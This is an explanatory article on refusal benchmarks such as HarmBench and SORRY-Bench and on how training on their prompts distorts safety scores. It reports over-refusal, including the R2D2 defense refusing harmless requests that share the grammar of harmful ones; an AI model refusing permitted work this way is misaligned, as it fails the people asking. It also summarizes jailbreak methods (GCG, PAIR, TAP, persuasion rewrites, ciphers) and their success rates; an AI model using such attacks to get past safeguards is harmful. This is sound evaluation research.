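# Benchmarks for refusal of harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and CASE-Bench) and how training on their prompts distorts test scores

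## What a refusal benchmark is and how a test leaks

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests and a method for judging whether a language model refuses or helps with each one. Developers use these benchmarks to measure how well they have trained a chat model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, harassment or weapons. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) uses the term for tests in which refusing is the only safe response to every question. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both from 2024, are well-known examples, and the later CASE-Bench reuses SORRY-Bench's prompts.

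The score is supposed to predict how a model responds to harmful requests that were not in its training data, so it becomes unreliable if the model was trained on the test prompts. Many of these prompt lists are public, and developers train models on huge amounts of public text. Safety training also pairs refusals with harmful requests much like those in a refusal benchmark. Test prompts or close variants of them can therefore end up in the training data, even if nobody intends to cheat. Researchers call this leakage or contamination.

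### Prompts, responses, judge and score

Every refusal benchmark has four parts: a list of prompts, the model's responses, a judge, and a score. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 prompts, ten for each of 44 topics, all phrased as instructions. An evaluator sends each prompt to the model and saves the response. The judge, usually another language model, then labels each response as fulfillment or refusal.

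Xie and colleagues label a response as fulfillment if it gives substantial content that directly assists with the request, even if it opens with an apology or adds an ethical warning. They label everything else as refusal, including a "sure" followed by nothing useful. Gibberish also counts as refusal, so a model too weak to understand a request is scored as if it had declined.

The fulfillment rate, which some papers call the compliance rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. A lower rate means the model refuses more. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a fulfillment rate of 30% on SORRY-Bench, which means it helped with roughly 132 of the 440 prompts.

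HarmBench uses the attack success rate (ASR), because its main purpose is to compare methods of getting models to misbehave. An attack method takes one harmful behavior and produces N test cases, each a prompt meant to bring that behavior about. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the rate as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is a test case, f(xᵢ) is the model's response, y is the behavior, and c is the judge, which returns 1 if the response carries out the behavior and 0 if not. The fulfillment rate is the same kind of average, usually over plain requests, so the arithmetic of leakage further down applies to both.

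A model that refuses everything gets a perfect 0% on both measures but is useless, as Xie and colleagues and Fraser and colleagues point out. Evaluators therefore also measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) measures this with 80,000 harmless prompts. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get the best score.

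### Training, validation and test sets

A language model is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training makes small changes to these numbers to bring the model's output closer to the text in a set of examples. In the first stage, pretraining, the examples are an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set, such as harmful requests paired with suitable refusals.

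After training, the model does better on the examples it saw. It usually improves on similar new examples too, but by less. Anyone deploying the model needs to know the size of that second improvement, so developers keep some examples out of training. They use the training set to adjust the model and the validation set to make decisions along the way, such as how long to train and which version to keep. They use the test set to measure the final score. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to refuse in a more supportive way, used 7,019 examples for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing.

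Someone who tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck, so that score overstates how good the model is, even though the model never trained on the validation prompts. A second held-out set, used only for testing, avoids this problem because it plays no part in the choice. HarmBench is split this way, with 100 behaviors for validation and 410 for testing, and has a rule against tuning on the test set.

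Holding prompts out of training only helps if they are really new to the model. If a developer randomly splits one old collection into training and test halves, the halves share authors, topics and phrasing, so a good score on the test half may be weak evidence of how the model handles requests from other sources.

### Four degrees of leakage

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines contamination as test information reaching the training set and making the score too optimistic. Contamination can be divided into four degrees, from the closest match with the test to the loosest. Most measurements of leakage come from tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, where research on it started.

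**Exact copies** are test prompts that appear word for word in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, finds that some test items originally came from the web, while others were reused by other benchmarks and online quizzes or quoted as examples in papers and blogs. Occasionally a match is a coincidence. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on a group of benchmarks, including the test questions, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 43% to 96%.

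Training a model on paraphrases or translations of test prompts raises its score nearly as much as training on the originals. Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on reworded questions from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on the set rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. They reworded the questions so that a search for matching strings of words would find nothing.

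**Prompts from the same source.** A test can leak even if its own prompts stay out of training, because other prompts from the same collection may get in. Safety research is prone to this because its datasets are often built from one another. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 published in 2023. A developer can therefore train and test a model on prompts from the same collection even when the two datasets have different names and authors.

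Training on material from the same source as a test can raise a model's score even when the test questions are left out. Zhou and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2 on only the official training portions of their benchmarks, and its score on one reading test, RACE-Middle, rose from 28% to 62%. When they used only MMLU's training portion, the model's MMLU score rose by about nine points, but its accuracy on another test, GSM-8K, fell from 13% to 2%.

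At the loosest degree, the training and test prompts share no text or source but are written in the same style, with the same length, imperative phrasing and alarming vocabulary. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls the general case distributional contamination, and argues that it changes what a score measures and, unlike closer matches, leaves no detectable inflation.

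The same paper suggests a practical way to divide these cases, by asking whether keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. Privacy would have kept copies and rewordings out of the training data, but not material that only shares a source or style with the test, because that material was never part of the test itself. HarmBench's rule similarly covers only test behaviors and ones "semantically identical" to them.

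### How far a leak moves the score

Suppose a share q of the test prompts has leaked. Let U be the model's fulfillment rate on unseen prompts and L its rate on leaked ones. The score S is then a weighted average:

S = (1 − q)U + qL

If a model helps with 30% of unseen prompts but has learned to refuse every leaked one, then U = 30% and L = 0. When a tenth of the test has leaked, S = 0.9 × 30% = 27%. On a 440-prompt test, 44 prompts would have leaked, and the model would give about 13 fewer harmful answers than if none had.

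Solving the formula for the leaked share gives q = (U − S)/(U − L). If the same model scores 10% and refuses every leaked prompt, q is 20/30, so two thirds of the test, or about 293 of 440 prompts, must have leaked. If the model still helped with 5% of the leaked prompts, the share would have to be 80%.

Because L cannot go below zero, direct leakage of a share q of the prompts can remove at most a share q of the score. If a score drops from 30% to 10% and an audit finds that a tenth of the prompts leaked, memorized prompts account for at most 3 of the 20 percentage points, and the rest of the drop must have another cause.

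The most likely candidate is U. The formula treats it as a fixed property of the model, but training changes behavior even on prompts that nobody copied. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on general question-and-answer data with the safety-related questions removed. The fulfillment rate on SORRY-Bench rose every time, although the training data contained no test prompts. Refusal training lowers U, as it should, but it matters whether U falls for harmful requests in general or only for those that resemble the benchmark's prompts.

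An experiment on reasoning tests shows how a model's benchmark score can rise without a similar improvement in the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning test MuSR in half and trained a model on reworded versions of one half. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model had not seen. It stayed flat on a related test, TrueDetective, though this is weaker evidence because the model scored close to guessing on that test. They call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but mostly not to other tests.

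A refusal score can be misleading even after every leaked prompt is removed. For example, training might lower U from 30% to 12% on unseen benchmark prompts, while the model still helps with 30% of harmful requests that ordinary users phrase in their own way. If a tenth of the test has leaked and L = 0, the score is 10.8%. Deleting the leaked prompts correctly raises it to 12%, and the formula still holds, but U no longer matches the rate for ordinary requests, which is 18 points higher.

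### Why a small leak disappears in noise

A score from 440 prompts is an estimate, and a different 440 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different one. For a rate of 30%, the standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 440) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 4.3 points either way. A measured 30% therefore fits a true rate anywhere between roughly 26% and 34%.

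The 27% from the example above lies well inside that range. With L = 0, a leak has to cover about 14% of the test, some 63 prompts, to shift the score by the full margin. Comparing two models is harder because both scores have error. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 6 points, and a leak has to cover around a fifth of the test to produce a gap that large. Comparing the models prompt by prompt can usually detect a smaller gap, because both face the same easy and hard prompts. These figures are rough because benchmark prompts are chosen deliberately, not at random. A larger test would reduce the noise but would not change the bias from a leak.

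Scores also vary with the random seed used in fine-tuning, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning run with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the fulfillment rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Both models were tested on the same 440 prompts, so this nine-point spread comes on top of the 4.3 points from sampling prompts. Published results often come without estimates of uncertainty. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of refusal training, states that its evaluation code produces no confidence intervals and that all its values are point estimates.

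Even a fairly large leak can look like ordinary progress. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that its model's training data contained GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The model's score on the test's Diamond subset rose smoothly from 32.3 to 43.4 over the last phase of training, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. Scores on a coding test rose by 18 points over the same period, so the 11-point gain did not seem odd to the developers. They learned of the leak because outsiders inspected the data.

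### One right answer for every prompt

The right response to all 440 prompts in a refusal test is to decline, so knowing the answer to some of them is enough to answer the rest. This isn't true of a mathematics test, where each question has to be worked out separately. A refusal test can therefore leak through its prompts alone. A model trained on them can score well by recognizing the type of prompt, even if it doesn't remember any particular one.

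Prompts of this type are easy to recognize. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that prompts in HarmBench and an older set, AdvBench, use openly alarming words far more than realistic requests would. Some evidence also suggests that models react to wording alone. XSTest, an over-refusal test, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that several models refused harmless prompts considerably more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench. The rates were low, at 4.2% for Llama-3-8B and 0.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B. This shows that surface wording can trigger a refusal, but not that it causes most refusals.

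One result seems to point the other way. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on texts that resembled the MuSR items without duplicating them, and its accuracy on MuSR barely changed. This result probably does not carry over to refusal, because a model must still work out the answer to a reasoning question that looks familiar, whereas it can refuse a harmful prompt just because the prompt looks familiar. That is an inference from how the tests are built, not a measurement. In 2024, Xie and colleagues said they did not know whether contamination would become as serious for safety benchmarks as it already was for capability benchmarks.

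Reacting to style isn't always a fault either, since a model should refuse when someone asks for help with a crime in openly criminal language. But that refusal doesn't show that the model will also refuse the same request in bland wording. An over-refusal test may not expose this gap. A model that refused everything written in the benchmark's style and answered everything else would have a fulfillment rate near zero and, unless the harmless prompts closely imitated that style, a low over-refusal rate as well.

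## HarmBench and its rule against tuning on the test set

HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful behaviors with a standard procedure for testing whether a language model will carry them out. Mazeika and colleagues at the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety and three other institutions released it in February 2024. At the time, each paper on automated attacks tended to use its own test. The researchers counted at least nine setups and concluded that results from different papers could not be compared. They built HarmBench as a common test, with a held-out test set and a rule against tuning on it.

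### Choosing the behaviors

HarmBench bases its behaviors on the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, which GPT-4 condensed into one summary. Several of the researchers used this summary as a guide to write behaviors by hand, looking for requests that would break laws or widely held norms. The behaviors fall into seven topics: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm.

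Mazeika and colleagues also tried to remove requests with common innocent uses, such as writing encryption functions. A criminal might want these for ransomware, but developers need them for security software, so a model that refused would fail most of the people who asked. The researchers had found many such requests in earlier tests, and they went through their own candidates several times to remove or alter any they found. A refusal benchmark needs this step because it counts every helpful answer as a failure.

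HarmBench also aimed to include tasks where a model would add something to what a search engine offers. To check this, one author took 20 random behaviors from each of three sets and spent up to ten minutes per behavior looking for a web page with the information needed to carry it out. The author found one for 55% of the behaviors from MaliciousInstruct, an older test, 50% of those from AdvBench, and 0% of HarmBench's contextual behaviors, which come with a passage of text that the request refers to.

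Those percentages correspond to 11, 10 and 0 behaviors out of 20. Zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and a longer search might have found more. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but it applies only to the contextual behaviors, which make up about a fifth of HarmBench. HarmBench did not require the rest to be hard to find online.

| Type | What the model receives | Total | Validation | Test |
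|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A request on its own | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Copyright | A request to reproduce a protected text | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Contextual | A request and a passage it refers to | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Multimodal | A request and an image | 110 | 20 | 90 |

Therefore, only 320 of the 410 test behaviors apply to text-only models. Fifty of the multimodal behaviors involve solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

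### From behavior to score

HarmBench first uses an attack method to turn each behavior into test cases. The simplest method, direct request, uses the behavior's text as the prompt, so its result is close to an ordinary fulfillment rate. The model then responds to each test case, always picking the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) and stopping after 512 tokens. Finally, a judge labels the responses. The ASR is the average given earlier, where f(xᵢ) is the truncated response.

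Earlier papers had no agreed output length, and many judged responses by searching for stock refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that under this kind of judging, changing the length could shift the ASR by up to 30%. A likely reason is that a longer response has more text in which an apology might appear. Two papers could then report very different rates for the same attack on the same model just because one let the model write more. HarmBench uses 512 tokens so that the rate can stabilize. The limit suits models that answer straight away, but a model that writes out long reasoning first might reach it before producing anything harmful, and would then look safer than it is.

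For all behaviors except copyright, HarmBench uses a judge fine-tuned for the task from Llama 2 13B, a Meta chat model. HarmBench collected responses from 10 to 20 chat models, used GPT-4 to label them, and retrained the judge on the cases where its labels differed from GPT-4's. It did this 15 times. The judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result is faulty, such as code with errors, so that incompetence doesn't count as refusal.

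The judge agreed with human labels on 93.2% of 600 responses. GPT-4 with an earlier paper's instructions agreed on 88.4%, and AdvBench's phrase search on 69.9%. But the judge was trained on responses to all of HarmBench's behaviors, so 93.2% is its accuracy on familiar requests. Anyone who uses it on another benchmark, such as SORRY-Bench, needs to check its accuracy again.

HarmBench checks copyright behaviors separately, using a program that compares pieces of the response with hashes of the original text, which are short codes that cannot be turned back into the text. The program tolerates small differences, but the behavior counts as carried out only if the model reproduces the protected material. A model can therefore appear safe because it has not memorized the text. Koala 7B, a small model from 2023, carried out 48% of the standard test behaviors on direct request but none of the copyright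 behaviors under any attack. Copyright behaviors make up a quarter of the text test, so a low overall ASR can partly reflect a model's inability to reproduce copyrighted text.

The first results, from early 2024, covered 18 attack methods and 33 models, all now long out of date. Every attack failed against at least one model, but no model withstood all of the attacks. Within a model family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, while robustness differed greatly between families, so HarmBench argues that training matters more than size. On direct requests from the test set, the ASR ranged from 0.6% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 67.8% for Zephyr 7B, whose developers had trained it to be helpful but had not trained it to avoid harmful output.

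### What the rule covers

Mazeika and colleagues forbid researchers to tune an attack or a defense on the test behaviors, or on behaviors "semantically identical" to them. They are mainly concerned with attacks, because a method that researchers adjust by hand for each behavior is no longer automated. For a defense, the rule helps ensure that the score reflects how the model responds to new requests.

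HarmBench protects its judge in the same way. An attack that needs to check its own progress may not use the official judge, because it could then be optimized to exploit that judge's mistakes. HarmBench supplies a second judge instead, built from a different model and half of the training data. This second judge is somewhat less accurate, agreeing with human labels 88.6% of the time.

The rule doesn't define "tune". Training a model on test behaviors clearly counts. Trying several versions of a defense and keeping the one with the best test score probably does too, because the test behaviors, according to an appendix, "should not be used to develop attacks or defenses". It is less clear whether the rule covers accidental exposure, such as when a developer's web crawl picks up the public list of behaviors and the model is trained on it.

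### What counts as semantically identical

The HarmBench paper gives no test for semantic identity, but it used a working version of one to compare HarmBench with older datasets. It counted unique behaviors by merging requests for the same thing in different words, partly by hand and partly by program. In AdvBench's roughly 500 prompts, it found only 58 unique behaviors, or almost nine prompts per behavior, so it merged requests quite freely.

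Others have applied the rule much more narrowly. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a defense trained on harmful requests that a language model wrote. Its developers dropped any request with a BLEU score above 0.3 against one of HarmBench's standard behaviors. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, runs from 0 to 1 and counts the word sequences that two texts share. Others can check this threshold, but BLEU measures wording and not meaning, so a request for the same harmful act in different words can score near zero and stay in the training set. The filter also doesn't compare requests with HarmBench's contextual and copyright behaviors.

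Any such requests that the filter missed are still in use, because *Training with Honeypots* (2026), which presents a newer defense, uses the same dataset of about 5,000 prompt-response pairs.

How strictly people read the rule matters a lot for the standard behaviors, which make up half of the text test. Mazeika and colleagues modeled these behaviors on existing datasets, including AdvBench and the set from TDC 2023, a competition that several of the team had helped to run. "Modeled on" could mean a similar style or the same harmful acts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the TDC behaviors as "later assimilated into HarmBench", which suggests the same harmful acts.

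So a developer who trains on AdvBench without ever looking at HarmBench may still be training on requests that closely resemble those in HarmBench's test set. This could well break the rule if similarity is judged as loosely as it was when AdvBench was reduced to 58 behaviors, but much of the training might be allowed if similarity is measured by BLEU. The rule clearly allows training on other AdvBench requests that share only their source and style with the test set.

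Shared sources also complicate tests that look independent. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviors has one of three source labels: "TDC/HarmBench", "AdvBench" or "Original". In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) took training behaviors from HarmBench and tested their defense on JailbreakBench. This keeps HarmBench's test set out of training, but the training and test behaviors aren't fully independent, because some of JailbreakBench's behaviors share a source with HarmBench. Measuring the overlap between the two sets would require comparing the individual requests.

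### Who could enforce it

HarmBench's test behaviors and code are public, and researchers run the evaluation on their own machines with no outside party overseeing it. The project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces from a copy kept by the research group FAR AI, explain how to add a model, run the attacks and use the judges. They include no step for checking what a defense was trained on.

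The rule depends on researchers to follow it and on readers to notice violations. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) lists HarmBench and AdvBench among the sources of harmful prompts for training its defense, and also samples 100 HarmBench prompts for its experiments. Its description of the data doesn't specify which HarmBench split was used in either case, so readers can't tell whether the HarmBench training prompts all came from the validation set.

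Developers are best placed to check, because they have the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a scan of all the training data against 208 benchmarks. The developers removed documents that matched any of the 18 benchmarks whose results they report. They acknowledge that the scan misses paraphrased and translated items, so it cannot enforce a rule that applies to a prompt's meaning rather than its exact wording.

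NVIDIA's developers went further for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), using a language model to compare training samples with questions from 30 benchmarks and find paraphrases as well as copies. In trials with planted contamination, it detected 87.5% of the planted samples in one set and 79.1% in another. The method does not count similar style alone as contamination. That is reasonable for a mathematics test but more doubtful for a refusal test, where a model may be able to respond correctly just by recognizing the style.

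Outsiders can run such checks only if the developer publishes the data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) had access to data from the later stages of its models' training and searched it for the study's own test prompts, some of which came from HarmBench. The study dropped a prompt if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training message. It also searched for exact copies and applied a rule for removing whole templates. Together, these steps removed 240 prompts, 224 of which came from HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, ready-made texts that wrap around a harmful request.

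The match was therefore mostly with the wrappers, not the behaviors. The test also made mistakes on short prompts, sometimes matching a harmful request with a harmless one. Most of HarmBench's standard behaviors are a single sentence, so checking them with this test could produce the same mistakes.

### R2D2, the authors' own defense

Mazeika and colleagues also used HarmBench to test their own defense, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). It is a form of adversarial training, which means attacking a model during training and teaching it to withstand the attack. The attack was GCG, an automated method that optimizes the text of a prompt against a particular model. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one test case, far too long to start afresh at every training step, so the researchers maintained a pool of 180 test cases and kept improving them as the model changed.

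Each training step took eight cases from the pool, improved them with five rounds of GCG, and then adjusted the model. Over 500 steps, that comes to 4,000 updates, or about 22 per case. Every 50 steps, the authors reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. The adjustment minimized the sum of three terms:

L = −log(1 − f(t | x)) − log f(r | x) + L_SFT

Here f(t | x) is the probability that the model answers test case x with t, the harmful text the attack is meant to produce, and f(r | x) is the probability that it answers with a fixed refusal r. The first term lowers the probability of the harmful text, and the second raises the probability of the refusal. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

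HarmBench reports that GCG had an ASR of 5.9% against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, previously one of the most robust models. (Its detailed results for the test behaviors differ slightly, at 6.3% and 31.9%.) Zephyr 7B is a better baseline because it was trained from the same base model as R2D2, and R2D2 reuses much of its training code. The figures below are ASRs on the test behaviors, with Zephyr 7B first and R2D2 second.

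| Attack | Standard | Contextual | Copyright | All text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% → 0.0% | 91.4% → 23.5% | 8.8% → 1.3% | 69.4% → 6.3% |
| Direct request | 84.9% → 1.3% | 87.7% → 50.6% | 13.8% → 6.3% | 67.8% → 15.0% |
| PAIR | 69.2% → 57.2% | 86.4% → 65.4% | 11.3% → 11.3% | 59.1% → 47.8% |
| TAP | 84.3% → 78.6% | 91.4% → 76.5% | 11.3% → 13.8% | 67.8% → 61.9% |

PAIR and TAP are attacks in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts. R2D2 helped much less against them than against GCG, and HarmBench suggests training against several different attacks. Defenses can thus overfit to an attack much as they can to a list of prompts, but HarmBench's rule restricts only the prompts. It allowed R2D2's developers to train against GCG and then report the GCG score as their main result.

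The row for direct requests is more relevant to leakage, because it involves no attack. Zephyr helped with standard and contextual behaviors at almost the same rate, while R2D2 refused nearly all the standard ones but helped with half of the contextual ones. One would expect this if R2D2 had learned to recognize short, blunt requests better than harmful intent. Contextual requests may also be harder to recognize as harmful, since the average model in the study helped with about twice as many of them. But the gap isn't inevitable, since Llama 2 7B Chat helped with 0% of the standard behaviors and 2.5% of the contextual ones.

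The paper gives the size of R2D2's training pool, 180, but neither its account of the training setup nor its appendix on the experiments gives the source of the behaviors in it. The validation set has only 80 text behaviors, so the pool must have repeated behaviors or drawn on others.

Later papers suggest that HarmBench has a separate set of behaviors for training, which R2D2 probably used. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) trained its models on what it calls HarmBench's adversarial training dataset and tested them on the first 40 behaviors of the test set. Hu and colleagues refer to a HarmBench training split, and their figures of 1,600 prompts at 16 per behavior imply that they used 100 behaviors from it. Nothing suggests that R2D2 was trained on the test set.

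A separate list can still contain the same requests in other words, or requests from the same sources. If the training behaviors also come from AdvBench and TDC 2023, R2D2's 1.3% attack success rate (ASR) on standard behaviors partly measures how well it handles requests similar to its training data. Comparing its validation and test scores doesn't settle this. R2D2's direct-request ASR on standard behaviors was 0.0% on the validation set and 1.3% on the test set, and both rates are so close to zero that a leak in either set would hardly show.

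Better evidence that R2D2 reacted to style comes from Xhonneux and colleagues, who wrote 40 harmless requests, such as asking for a story, in the same grammatical form as HarmBench's behaviors. R2D2 often refused these requests, and the researchers concluded that it had overfitted to the grammar of its harmful training data. The HarmBench paper missed this because it checked R2D2's usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, and neither HarmBench nor MT-Bench measures over-refusal. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, against 6.5 for a comparable Mistral model.

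Xhonneux and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and 40 requests is a small sample. Their own models refused far fewer of the harmless requests than R2D2 did, although they were trained on HarmBench's adversarial training data. If R2D2 used the same data, its training method must also have contributed to its refusals, not just the style of the prompts.

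## SORRY-Bench and its prompts from earlier datasets

Researchers at Princeton and five other universities built SORRY-Bench partly from ten older datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Training a model on HarmBench or AdvBench may therefore expose it to some of SORRY-Bench's prompts or similar ones.

### Sorting the earlier prompts

Xie and colleagues wanted SORRY-Bench to correct an imbalance in older datasets, which had over three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. An average score on such a dataset mostly reflects the topics with the most prompts. The datasets' categories also didn't match. One had a single category for illegal activities, while another separated theft from tax fraud.

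The researchers first merged the older category lists and split up the vague categories. GPT-4 then sorted 3,656 existing prompts into the merged list, using "Others" for anything neutral, unclear or hard to place. Four of the authors read every prompt in "Others" and decided together whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated the sorting and review until all four agreed the list needed no more changes.

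The final list has 44 categories in four groups. Five categories cover hate speech, and 19 cover help with crimes or torts (civil wrongs). Another 15 cover potentially inappropriate topics, such as political campaigning and conspiracy theories. The last five cover advice a model may not be qualified to give, such as medical or legal advice.

Nine researchers then collected ten prompts for each category, taking about five categories each. They first chose suitable prompts from the older ones that GPT-4 had sorted, editing them where necessary. When these ran out, they wrote new ones and could use a search engine or an AI assistant. Each prompt had to be specific, phrased as an instruction, and clearly harmful in intent. Most also had to be requests that a model could not safely help with. Requests for medical or legal advice fit this last rule poorly, because a model can often answer them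 safely.

Each category has ten prompts, so every topic counts equally, however common or dangerous it is. The last two groups, on which developers' policies differ most, contain 200 of the 440 prompts and so determine 45% of the score. The dataset card for SORRY-Bench (2025) suggests that evaluators leave out categories they consider permissible.

The card lists ten sources: HarmfulQ, AdvBench, Do-Anything-Now, MaliciousInstruct, HEx-PHI, SimpleSafetyTests, FFT, ToxicChat, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The paper also refers to ten datasets but cites eleven works, and the extra one is Do-Not-Answer. Anyone checking a training set for SORRY-Bench's sources should probably look for all eleven.

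### The 2024 and 2025 versions

Xie and colleagues released the first version of SORRY-Bench in June 2024, with 450 prompts in 45 categories. The version they published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, has 440 prompts in 44 categories. They dropped the category "Impersonation" because its definition was ambiguous and most models helped with such requests to some degree.

If the other 440 prompts stayed the same, the change has only a small effect on scores. If a model's fulfillment rate on the old version is r and it helped with all ten deleted prompts, its new rate is (450r − 10)/440, which is lower by (1 − r) × 10/440. That is 1.6 percentage points for a model at 30%, and at most 2.3 for any model. GPT-4o's published rate fell from 31% to 30%, and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 18% to 16%. However, a leak of about 5% of the test would also lower a 30% rate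 by 1.6 points, so a careful comparison needs to use one version throughout.

Later papers use both versions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used 440 prompts, while *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) still describes 450 prompts and 45 topics. *REACT* (2026) tests on a pool of 450 prompts derived from the first version and states that this is not the official set. CASE-Bench also reuses SORRY-Bench's prompts, and a database of AI tests at Stanford AIMS Lab lists 450 of them. Category numbers also differ between versions. Fraud, for example, is number 15 in the first and 14 in the second.

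### How much of the test is old

Xie and colleagues compared their finished test with the older datasets and found that 26 of the 440 prompts, or 5.9%, were identical to earlier ones. To find partial matches, they treated each prompt as a set of words and calculated the Jaccard similarity

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of words two prompts share, divided by the number of different words in both together. They compared every SORRY-Bench prompt with each of the older prompts and kept the highest value. The average was 44.5%, and 75 prompts, or 17%, scored above 80%.

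The 75 should include the 26 identical prompts, which score 100%, leaving 49 near copies. The 80% threshold is strict because two prompts with ten distinct words each meet it only if they share at least nine.

Xie and colleagues take the average Jaccard similarity of 44.5% to mean that less than half of a typical prompt's words appear in its closest older match, but this understates the overlap. If two ten-word prompts share six words, they contain 14 different words between them, so their similarity is 6/14, or 43%, even though 60% of each prompt's words appear in the other. For prompts of equal length, a similarity of 44.5% means that they share about 62% of their words. Many of these will be common words like "a" and "how", so the figure doesn't show that the requests are alike. Like BLEU, Jaccard similarity can miss paraphrases.

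The formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of the effect on a model trained on the older datasets. Suppose the model helps with 30% of unseen prompts but has learned to refuse every prompt in the source datasets. If only the 26 identical prompts count as leaked, its score falls to 28.2%, well within the 4.3-point margin of error on a single score. If all 75 close matches count, it falls to 24.9%, a drop of about five points, which is slightly more than that margin. Neither figure includes the effect of training on prompts that share only a source or style with the test prompts.

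Few developers would train on all the source datasets, and Xie and colleagues don't report the overlap for each dataset. Other researchers have also found few exact copies. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* combined SORRY-Bench with prompts from HarmBench, AdvBench, OR-Bench and StrongREJECT, and removing duplicates reduced the total from 1,973 to 1,946. *REACT* found two exact matches between its pool and the 273 StrongREJECT prompts it used.

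The overlap is probably uneven across topics. The older datasets had plenty of prompts about fraud and hacking, so the collectors had less need to write new ones for those topics than for, say, animal-related crimes. If so, leakage would distort some category scores much more than the total. Each category has only ten prompts, so every leaked prompt that a model refuses but would otherwise have fulfilled lowers the category's fulfillment rate by ten percentage points.

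Results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench can't fully confirm each other, because both benchmarks draw on AdvBench and SORRY-Bench also draws on HarmBench.

### License and access

The license forbids training models on the dataset "for any harmful purpose". Training a model to refuse is unlikely to count as one, so this clause doesn't prevent leakage that would lower a fulfillment rate. The license permits use of the data for research and evaluation but doesn't mention safety training. Training a commercial model arguably falls outside those terms, but SORRY-Bench has no explicit rule against it like HarmBench's.

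Researchers must accept the license to get the prompts or the human labels, while the code and the judge are freely available. The SORRY-Bench project page describes the restriction as a way to prevent harm and misuse, and doesn't mention leakage. The license also forbids sharing the data with third parties, which should slow its spread.

Even so, part of the test is public. The paper prints one example prompt for each of the 44 categories, so a web crawl that includes the paper picks up a tenth of the test. The 26 identical prompts also appear in the older datasets. Despite the terms, PsychoSafe's developers used 37 of the prompts for safety training. Xie and colleagues suggested a private set of prompts as a future remedy.

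### What rewording does to the score

SORRY-Bench also has 20 linguistic mutations, which turn the 440 base prompts into 8,800 more. GPT-4 rewrote the prompts in six writing styles, such as slang, misspelled text and questions, and with five persuasion techniques. The researchers put the prompts into four codes or ciphers, including Morse code, and translated them into five languages with Google Translate.

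They tested eight models on the mutations. The table gives the change in fulfillment rate from the base prompts, in percentage points.

| Family | Mutations | GPT-4o (base rate 30%) | Mistral 7B v0.2 (base rate 67%) | All eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing styles | 6 | +2 to +19 | −13 to +30 | −13 to +30 |
| Persuasion | 5 | +52 to +65 | +5 to +22 | 0 to +67 |
| Encoding | 4 | −30 to +16 | −67 to −65 | −68 to +16 |
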